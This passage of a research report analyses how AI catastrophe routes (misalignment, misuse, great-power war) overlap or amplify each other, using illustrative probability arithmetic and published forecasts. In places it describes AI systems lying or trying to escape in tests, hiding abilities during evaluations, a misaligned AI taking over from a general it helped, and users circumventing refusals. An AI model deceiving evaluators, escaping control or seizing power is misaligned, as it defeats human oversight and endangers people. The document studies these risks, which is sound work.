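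The influence could run in the other direction if a misaligned system recruited human allies or set rivals against each other, as Carlsmith and Christiano both suggest. This route to catastrophe is supported only by argument. AI could also make war more likely without having aims of its own. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI able to locate nuclear submarines would make a first strike more tempting, and that states might put their nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert if they even suspected a rival had it. It also cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in language models. Those models are now obsolete, and *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that well-trained AI might make military decisions more reliable.

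These dangers could also follow one another. Chin gives the example of an AI race that worsens international tensions until an authoritarian regime uses AI to hack another country's autonomous weapons. A forecaster could classify the result as misuse or conflict, and also as misalignment if the hacked weapons then pursued aims of their own.

### Disasters that prompt safeguards

An early misuse disaster could reduce the total risk by serving as a warning, as the anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report suggested, but only if people knew that AI was involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a pathogen designed with AI might look like a natural one. The company whose model helped design it might not have kept the conversation, especially if its filters had not flagged it as dangerous.

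People might also know about the danger and do little. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in tests as "a collective shrug". *Preparing for a warning shot* is slightly more hopeful. It argues that a public but survivable display of misalignment before a catastrophe now looks more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that almost nobody is working on how to use one.

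On 12 September 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Berkowitz links this to public fear, pressure from legislators and the companies' interest in avoiding harsher rules. Their endorsement is therefore evidence that alarm can change what companies say, but not that a misuse disaster would do the same.

The benefit of alarm is also easy to overestimate. Some of the same companies were discussing a shared standards body that month, but *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that those talks had begun before the alarm, after an essay published in July.

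On 29 September six American companies signed a modest set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan notes that the agreement includes safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

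Rivalry can also weaken the response to a warning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese competitors. He thinks slowing down further would create a serious security risk of its own. A forecaster who expects a disaster to bring strong safeguards should therefore expect weaker safeguards if it happens during a close race.

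Safeguards can also create risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes surveillance that governments introduce to stop terrorists or prevent an AI takeover, and then never remove. If a dictatorship inherited that surveillance, a safeguard against one catastrophe would have helped to cause another. Other safeguards would protect against only one danger. Tighter checks on who can order DNA, for example, would do little to stop a misaligned system that had no use for a pathogen.

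### One catastrophe in place of another

A disaster can also reduce the risk from another route by destroying what that route depends on. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country about to fall permanently behind might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres, and that either attack could stop work there almost at once. If the system there was misaligned, the attack might prevent a takeover.

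Whether this lowers the total depends on what the attack leads to. A limited strike that ended in a ceasefire and a long pause in AI development could lower it, but one that started a nuclear war might only replace one existential catastrophe with another. The same paper lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, because a country that expects its rival to gain complete dominance has a reason to attack first.

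This substitution can make a sum too high. Suppose a war would destroy civilisation in 2040, and a misaligned AI would have taken over in 2050 if the war had not happened. A forecaster who imagines each route without the other would count that future twice, although the takeover never happens. We have no observational evidence of how often one existential catastrophe would prevent another, because none has happened.

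### Aligned AI in the wrong hands

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine a different relationship, in which reducing the risk of misalignment increases the risk of misuse. They begin with an apparent dilemma. A sufficiently capable AI may take power if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to take power.

They consider two reasons to doubt that misaligned AI would seize power. Extreme power might not be worth the effort of getting it, and an AI might act on habits suited to particular situations instead of pursuing a single goal. They reply that a system far superior to humans would gain power easily, and that planning is so useful that advanced systems will probably be able to do it. But they accept that AI with limited goals, or AI that doesn't plan, might be less dangerous.

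The simplest argument that alignment increases misuse is that aligned AI, by definition, does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this settles the matter, because the risk of misuse depends on whose goals the AI shares. If the AI gave weight to the interests of everyone who could be harmed, there would be no excluded group for it to exploit. An AI's goals could also match its operators' current goals but stay fixed when theirs change, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment. This would make a long plan for seizing power harder to carry out, although the AI might later become misaligned. Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on the techniques people actually use.

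Some techniques train a model on feedback about which of its answers are better. This tends to make the model more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone who wants a weapon. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a version in which an AI model supplies the feedback, warns that the method makes harmful systems easier to train.

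Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make a model more honest or less prone to seek power, but it can also do the reverse. Anyone who steals a model, or a government with authority over its developers, could use either technique to give it new goals. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, has a similar weakness, because a dictator might be the one correcting it.

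Partly successful alignment could be the worst case, because an AI might be aligned well enough to help with one catastrophic attack but not well enough to rule out a later takeover. An example is the AI that helps a general seize power and then takes control from the general.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they call the matter speculative. They point out that failing to prevent misuse is different from making it more likely. There is good evidence that people can get around or remove safeguards, but this supports only the claim that the techniques fail to prevent misuse. To argue that the techniques make misuse more likely, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mainly compare aligned AI with AI that has had no alignment training, which would be too unpredictable to carry out anyone's plan.

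That comparison is less useful for judging the next piece of safety research. Companies will train AI to follow instructions anyway, because customers pay for it, so the relevant measure is how much further work adds to each risk. Some of that work may add little to the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest robustness research, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, and AI control, which covers methods for limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. But robustness is a problem if the AI's original goals were bad and nobody can redirect it.

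They are more optimistic about laws and institutions. Less racing, independent risk assessments and clear liability would plausibly reduce both misalignment and misuse, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. They are unsure about releasing powerful models for anyone to download. That would give more people the means to misuse AI, but it would also help independent safety researchers and make it harder for a few people to control all the powerful systems.

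### Why a tradeoff can make the total larger

In a footnote to *Against racing to AGI*, the same two researchers say that the risks "may even be anti-correlated". Learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely. One reason is that an AI that never turns on its operators is probably one they can use. The researchers offer this as a suggestion and give no estimate.

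Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment succeeds. If it fails, there is a 20% chance of a takeover and no chance of catastrophic misuse. If it succeeds, there is a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse and no chance of a takeover. The probability of catastrophe is then 10% from misalignment and 5% from misuse, for a total of 15%.

A forecaster who ignores the tradeoff could overestimate the total. If they picture badly aligned AI when estimating takeover risk and well-aligned AI when estimating misuse risk, they get 20% and 10%. These add up to 30%, twice the correct total, because no future contains both kinds of AI.

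But if the forecaster already has the right route probabilities, a negative relationship makes the total larger, because it leaves less overlap to subtract.

| Illustrative relationship between the routes | Misalignment | Misuse | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| The routes are independent | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
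| The two never happen together | 10% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

The tradeoff also affects how much alignment research is worth. In the example, making alignment certain to succeed would remove the 10% risk of takeover but raise the risk of misuse from 5% to 10%. The total risk would fall by 5 percentage points instead of 10. Alignment would still be worth achieving, but the 10% takeover risk would overstate the benefit.

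### Shared causes that look like amplification

Weak governance is an example of a shared cause, because it could make both a serious misuse incident and an AI takeover more likely. In this illustration, governance is equally likely to be weak or strong, and misuse incidents do not affect the chance of a takeover.

| Illustrative governance | Chance of a misuse incident | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
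| Weak | 40% | 10% |
| Strong | 10% | 2% |
| Average | 25% | 6% |

Here the chance of a takeover is 8.4% in futures with a misuse incident and 5.2% in futures without one. A takeover is about 1.6 times as likely in futures with an incident because an incident is a sign that governance is probably weak, not because incidents cause takeovers. Preventing every incident without changing governance would leave the chance of a takeover at 6%. If incidents caused the difference, preventing them would lower it to 5.2%.

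Only that second case is amplification. As with the war forecasts, the distinction matters more for deciding what to prevent than for calculating a total. But a forecaster with the right probability for each route can still get the total wrong by treating the routes as independent. A shared cause makes catastrophes coincide more often than independence implies, so the calculated total would be too high.

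Grey and Segerie use the term "risk amplifiers" for competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures, which they say make every kind of AI risk worse. In this report's terms, most of these are shared causes. Competitive pressure is a shared cause because it makes developers careless about several dangers at once, but it can also start a conflict.

The spread of powerful AI to more people can raise the risk of misalignment as well as misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that more developers would then have to agree to a pause, which makes a loss of control more likely.

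Gan's model suggests a possible exception. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The model also covers only misalignment, so it doesn't show whether slower development would make up for giving the same discoveries to people who want to misuse them.

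## How far the missing interactions could move the figures

Some of these effects would raise the total and others would lower it, and almost nobody has measured them. Simple arithmetic can still show how large the error would be if a forecaster counted one catastrophe under two routes, estimated a route as if nothing went wrong on the others, or overlooked catastrophes that need two failures. The inputs to the calculations below are illustrative unless the text names who published them.

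### Counting a catastrophe more than once

Suppose a forecaster has the right probability for each route: 10% for misalignment, 5% for misuse and 5% for conflict. Every AI catastrophe falls under at least one route, but the forecaster doesn't know how many fall under two or three.

The total can't be below 10%, because every future with a misalignment catastrophe is a future with a catastrophe. It is exactly 10% if all the misuse and conflict catastrophes also involve misalignment.

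It can't be above 20% either. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 100 go on the misalignment list, 50 on the misuse list and 50 on the conflict list, which makes 200 entries. Each catastrophic future takes up at least one entry, so there are at most 200 of them. In general:

largest route probability ≤ total ≤ sum of the route probabilities

The upper limit is a standard result in probability. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026), a mathematical paper, uses it to get a quick but conservative limit on the risk that a decision fails at least one of several requirements.

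If the routes are independent, the forecaster can multiply the chances of avoiding each one and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 18.8%

Assuming independence therefore lowers the sum by only 1.2 percentage points, while assuming full overlap lowers it by 10. The next table repeats the calculation for a more optimistic and a more pessimistic forecaster.

| Illustrative route probabilities | Total with full overlap | Total if independent | Total with no overlap |
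|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 1% | 1.99% | 2% |
| 10%, 5%, 5% | 10% | 18.8% | 20% |
| 40%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 61.6% | 80% |

If the routes are independent, adding their probabilities overstates the total by almost nothing for an optimist, but by 18 points for the pessimist in the bottom row. If the routes overlap fully, the total is half the sum in every row. With three routes, full overlap can't bring the total below a third of the sum, because the total then equals the largest of the three probabilities, which is at least a third of their sum.

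Correlation between the routes can change the total within these limits, but cannot raise it above the sum. A forecaster who adds three sound estimates and then raises the result "because the risks are correlated" is making a mistake. If wars make AI takeovers more likely, the 10% for misalignment should already include that effect.

The same restriction applies to copulas, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests using. Copulas are functions that describe how strongly several risks go together while leaving the probability of each one unchanged. A forecaster could use a copula to find where between 10% and 20% the total lies, but not to correct a route probability that was too low to begin with.

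### Estimating a route as if the others stayed quiet

A route probability will be too low if the forecaster pictured a peaceful world and war makes that route more dangerous. Let p be the probability of catastrophe by one route without a severe conflict, q the chance of a severe conflict, and k the number by which the conflict multiplies the risk. The true route probability averages over both conditions:

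(1 − q) × p + q × kp = p(1 + q(k − 1))

If the risk without a conflict (p) is 8% and the chance of a conflict (q) is 30%, a conflict that doubles the risk makes the true figure 10.4%, and one that triples it makes the figure 12.8%. An estimate of 8% would be 2.4 points too low in the first case and 4.8 in the second.

There is a ceiling on this error, because the risk during a conflict, kp, can't exceed 100%. With p at 8%, k can be at most 12.5. Every severe conflict would then end in catastrophe, and the true figure would be:

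(0.7 × 8%) + 30% = 35.6%

The calculation shows that the error can't be larger than q, the chance of the conflict, though the 35.6% figure is unsuitable as a forecast. If someone thinks a severe conflict has a 2% chance, their estimate can be at most 2 percentage points too low for this reason, however dangerous they think AI would be in wartime.

Whether 30% is a sensible value for q depends on what counts as severe. According to *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors*, the researcher Stephen Clare put the chance of a direct conflict between great powers this century at about 45%, and of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10%. With p at 8% and k at 3, a q of 45% gives a true figure of 15.2%, and a q of 10% gives 9.6%. The 15.2% is probably too high, because the 45% includes brief clashes that wouldn't triple the risk.

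There is less evidence for k. The best published figures are the quick forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023. The concerned group gave an 11.5% chance of a war between major powers by 2030, and put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% with such a war and 18.9% without one. That makes k about 2.1. Weighting the two risks by the chance of war gives 21.3%, so a member of the group who forgot about war would underestimate the risk by 2.4 points. For the sceptics, the same calculation raises the risk from 0.12% to 0.1216%.

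In *The Precipice*, Ord asked how much existential risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war in the next hundred years. He guessed about a tenth, which is more than one percentage point of his 1 in 6 estimate for total existential risk.

The concerned group's figures imply almost the same share, since 2.4 is about 11% of 21.3. The agreement is partly luck, because Ord considered existential risks of every kind over a century, while the group considered AI risk and wars in the next seven years. Both estimates may also include shared causes. Still, they are the only comparable published numbers of this kind, and both suggest that leaving out great-power war would make an estimate about a tenth too low.

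Ord's tenth also implies a value for the multiplier k, because q(k − 1) must be one-ninth. If he meant a war as bad as the Second World War, and Clare's 10% is right, k is about 2.1. If he meant any direct conflict, at 45%, k is only about 1.25.

The concerned group's 2.4 points could be too low for the century as a whole, because their 18.9% assumes no major war by 2030 but one could still happen later. If war had a 45% chance of happening and doubled the risk (an illustrative combination of two people's views), an estimate that assumed peace throughout would need to rise by 45%.

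### Catastrophes that no route included

Amplification only scales up a risk that already exists, so hybrid catastrophes need their own calculation:

added risk = P(both failures happen) × P(catastrophe, given both)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that terrorists use AI to paralyse a country's government for several months, and a 20% chance that a misaligned AI system takes control of much of the country's infrastructure. Society could survive either failure alone, but if both happen, there is a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe.

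If the failures are independent, both happen in 4% of futures and the added risk is 1%. If they always happen together, both happen in 20% of futures and the added risk is 5%. If they never happen together, the added risk is zero.

Correlation therefore lowers the total by making route catastrophes overlap, and raises it by making survivable failures coincide. Which effect is larger depends on the forecaster's estimates for the separate routes. With routes of 10%, 5% and 5%, the total including the hybrid is 19.6% if everything is independent, but at most 15% if everything coincides. With routes of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the total is 3% if everything is independent and up to 6% if everything coincides. A forecaster with low estimates for the separate routes has more reason to worry about a common cause, such as incompetent government.

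Modeling only two failures may also understate the added risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a "perfect storm" in which several kinds of AI harm weaken society until it collapses, without any single decisive event, and calls for formal models of how such harms compound. In a simple model with five kinds of survivable failure, each with an independent 20% chance of occurring, there are ten possible pairs. If each pair that occurs has its own 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the added risk is 8.6%, compared with 1% for only two kinds of failure.

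Sienicki and Sienicki also describe disturbances that people could manage separately but not together. They don't claim that this is more likely than a catastrophe with one large cause. The 25% is the weakest input in the calculation, because there is no evidence for it. It would also have to change with the endpoint. It might be reasonable for a permanent loss of human control, but it is surely far too high for an outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

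### What a missing point would do to a published figure

A missing percentage point matters much more to a low estimate than to a high one. Adding it would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI to 1.38%, more than three times as much, but would raise Ord's 10% for unaligned AI only to 11%. The change to Ord's estimate is too small to matter for his purpose, since he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

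The superforecasters would probably reject the inputs that produce a whole percentage point. But their estimate is only 0.38%, so even a small addition would change it noticeably. If two serious failures had a 4% chance of both happening, and together led to extinction just under 1% of the time, the combination would raise the estimate by about a tenth. A superforecaster would have to be more than 99% sure that humanity would survive the combination to ignore it.

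Amplification multiplies the risk, so it raises low and high estimates by the same proportion. A 30% chance of a conflict that doubles the risk would raise 0.38% to 0.49% and 10% to 13%, an increase of 30% in both cases.

Before adjusting anybody's number, a reader has to check that the error is one the forecaster could have made.

| Kind of estimate | Counting twice | Picturing a quiet world | Overlooking hybrids |
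|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of several routes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| One route, such as Carlsmith's 5% | Only if someone adds it to other routes | Possible | Possible for hybrids that end in that route's catastrophe |
| Single total for all routes | No | Only if the forecaster forgot | Only if the forecaster forgot |

An all-things-considered estimate should already include both amplification and hybrids. The AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment is such an estimate, so adding a percentage point for wartime takeovers would count them twice if respondents had already taken them into account. The superforecasters' 0.38% also covers every way AI could cause extinction. Raising it to 1.38% tests how sensitive the figure is, but would correct it only if there were evidence that the forecasters had left something out.

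The gap between the tournament's total and the sum of its estimates for individual causes isn't such evidence, because it has several simpler explanations. The small gap in Ord's table isn't either, because rounding could produce it.

Carlsmith's estimate may not account for war, since his report discusses competition at length but hardly mentions war. If his 5% assumed peace, a 30% chance of a conflict that doubles the risk would raise it to 6.5%, and the same chance of one that triples the risk would raise it to 8%. Within about a year, he raised his estimate to more than 10%, a larger change than either of these.

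### Comparison with the disagreement between forecasters

Estimates often vary much more between people, endpoints and questions than they would under any of these adjustments. The next table contains only published figures.

| Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low and high values for every premise | 0.1% | 40% | 400 |
| Sceptics and concerned forecasters, on the same question | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
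| Sceptics, with a narrow and a wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 0.12% | 7.6% | 63 |
| Christiano, for most humans dying and for humanity irreversibly messing up its future | 20% | 46% | 2.3 |
| AI researchers' medians, for AI advances and for inability to control AI | 5% | 10% | 2 |

The concerned group's war forecasts imply that including war would multiply an estimate by about 1.1. Tripling the risk in the illustrative calculation gives a factor of 1.6. A factor of 1.6 is close to the effect of changing the endpoint or the wording for someone whose estimate is already high, but much smaller than the gap between sceptics and their opponents.

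The formula for the ceiling confirms that war can't explain that gap. The sceptics gave a 2% chance of a major war by 2030. Even if every such war led to an AI catastrophe, their estimate of the risk would rise only to about 2.1%, roughly a tenth of the concerned group's figure. To agree, the two groups would have to change their minds about something else, such as how likely AI is to escape control in peacetime.

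AI researchers disagree just as widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. An extra 5 points would be hard to notice in a range that wide.

It would be easier to notice in the answers of the 241 language models that Kauk asked the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. However, this agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right or that it includes interactions. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If those people left out interactions, a model that repeats their numbers does too.

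Kauk told the models in the prompt that causes "can interact" but required them to choose the most important one. They chose rogue AI in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. A general's coup that ends with the AI in charge would be counted only as rogue AI. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates. The maximum setting raised the upper end of their 90% intervals by 2.7 points, but Kauk didn't test whether the models' reasoning had included combinations of causes.

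In the tournament's companion survey of the public, the form of the question changed the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by a factor of roughly a million. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the tournament's staff said the size of this effect had surprised the organisers, and called the forecasting of low probabilities "very little studied". Superforecasters asked for the chance of a hybrid catastrophe would also be forecasting a low probability, so their answers might depend heavily on how the question was put.

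### Whether an interaction term can justify any number

A critic could object that k is a free parameter. With p at 8% and q at 30%, someone who wants a high total can choose a large k and get up to 35.6%, while someone who wants a low one can argue that war would destroy the chip factories, set k to zero and get 5.6%. Hybrids allow even more freedom, since people can always imagine another pair of failures.

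Researchers can't settle the choice with data. Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, whereas insurers can check flood risk models against flood records.

The usual reply is that leaving an interaction out also gives it a value. Ignoring war sets k to 1, and ignoring hybrids sets their probability to zero. Neither value is better supported by evidence than a k of 2.

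*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models AI-assisted cyberattacks as its example. Models of this type normally include a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens in some way the modellers didn't list. The paper acknowledges that the term is important but sets it to zero for simplicity. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, as long as readers remember that the result covers only the listed paths.

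The same model omits the link between how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, although the paper notes that easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. For example, if half of all years had 100 attackers who succeeded 10% of the time, and the other half had 300 who succeeded 30% of the time, there would be an average of 50 successful attacks a year. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives only 40.

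Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. If AI systems hide their abilities during tests, every risk model that relies on those tests will produce estimates that are too low, and averaging them won't correct the error. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that the chance that tests miss abilities will matter more than any other parameter.

The reply shows that zero isn't a neutral choice, but it doesn't support any particular alternative. A better defence against the charge of arbitrariness is that k is less free than it looks. Suppose a forecaster says that their 8% already averages over war and peace. If war triples the risk and has a 30% chance, the risk must be 5% in peacetime and 15% in wartime:

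(0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 15%) = 8%

A larger k would lower the peacetime figure and leave the 8% unchanged. Using k to raise an estimate requires first showing that the estimate was for peacetime only.

Forecasters can make an interaction's effect easy to check by publishing the risk of catastrophe with a war, the risk without one and the chance of war, instead of only a multiplier. Others can then dispute each number separately. They can also see whether the forecaster considered effects that lower the risk. There is reason to be suspicious if every interaction term changes the risk in the same direction.

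An estimate doesn't need a term for every possible pair of routes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* asks assessors to look for pairs of an AI system's features that together open a new path to harm or make an existing one worse, and suggests testing which combinations matter most. These features, such as abilities and knowledge of a subject, belong to a single system, but the same approach would work for routes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists capturing such dependencies as part of a central challenge in modelling AI risk.

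A rough value for k can change how people rank the dangers, even if it hardly changes the total. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The concerned group's forecasts imply that major wars before 2030 add 2.4 percentage points to the risk from AI, which is more than the top of that range, although shared causes may account for some of the increase. Someone who accepted both estimates would think the greatest danger of a war between major powers is that it might make an AI catastrophe more likely. The sceptics' forecasts imply an increase of less than 0.002 percentage points, so they would still consider the weapons the greatest danger.
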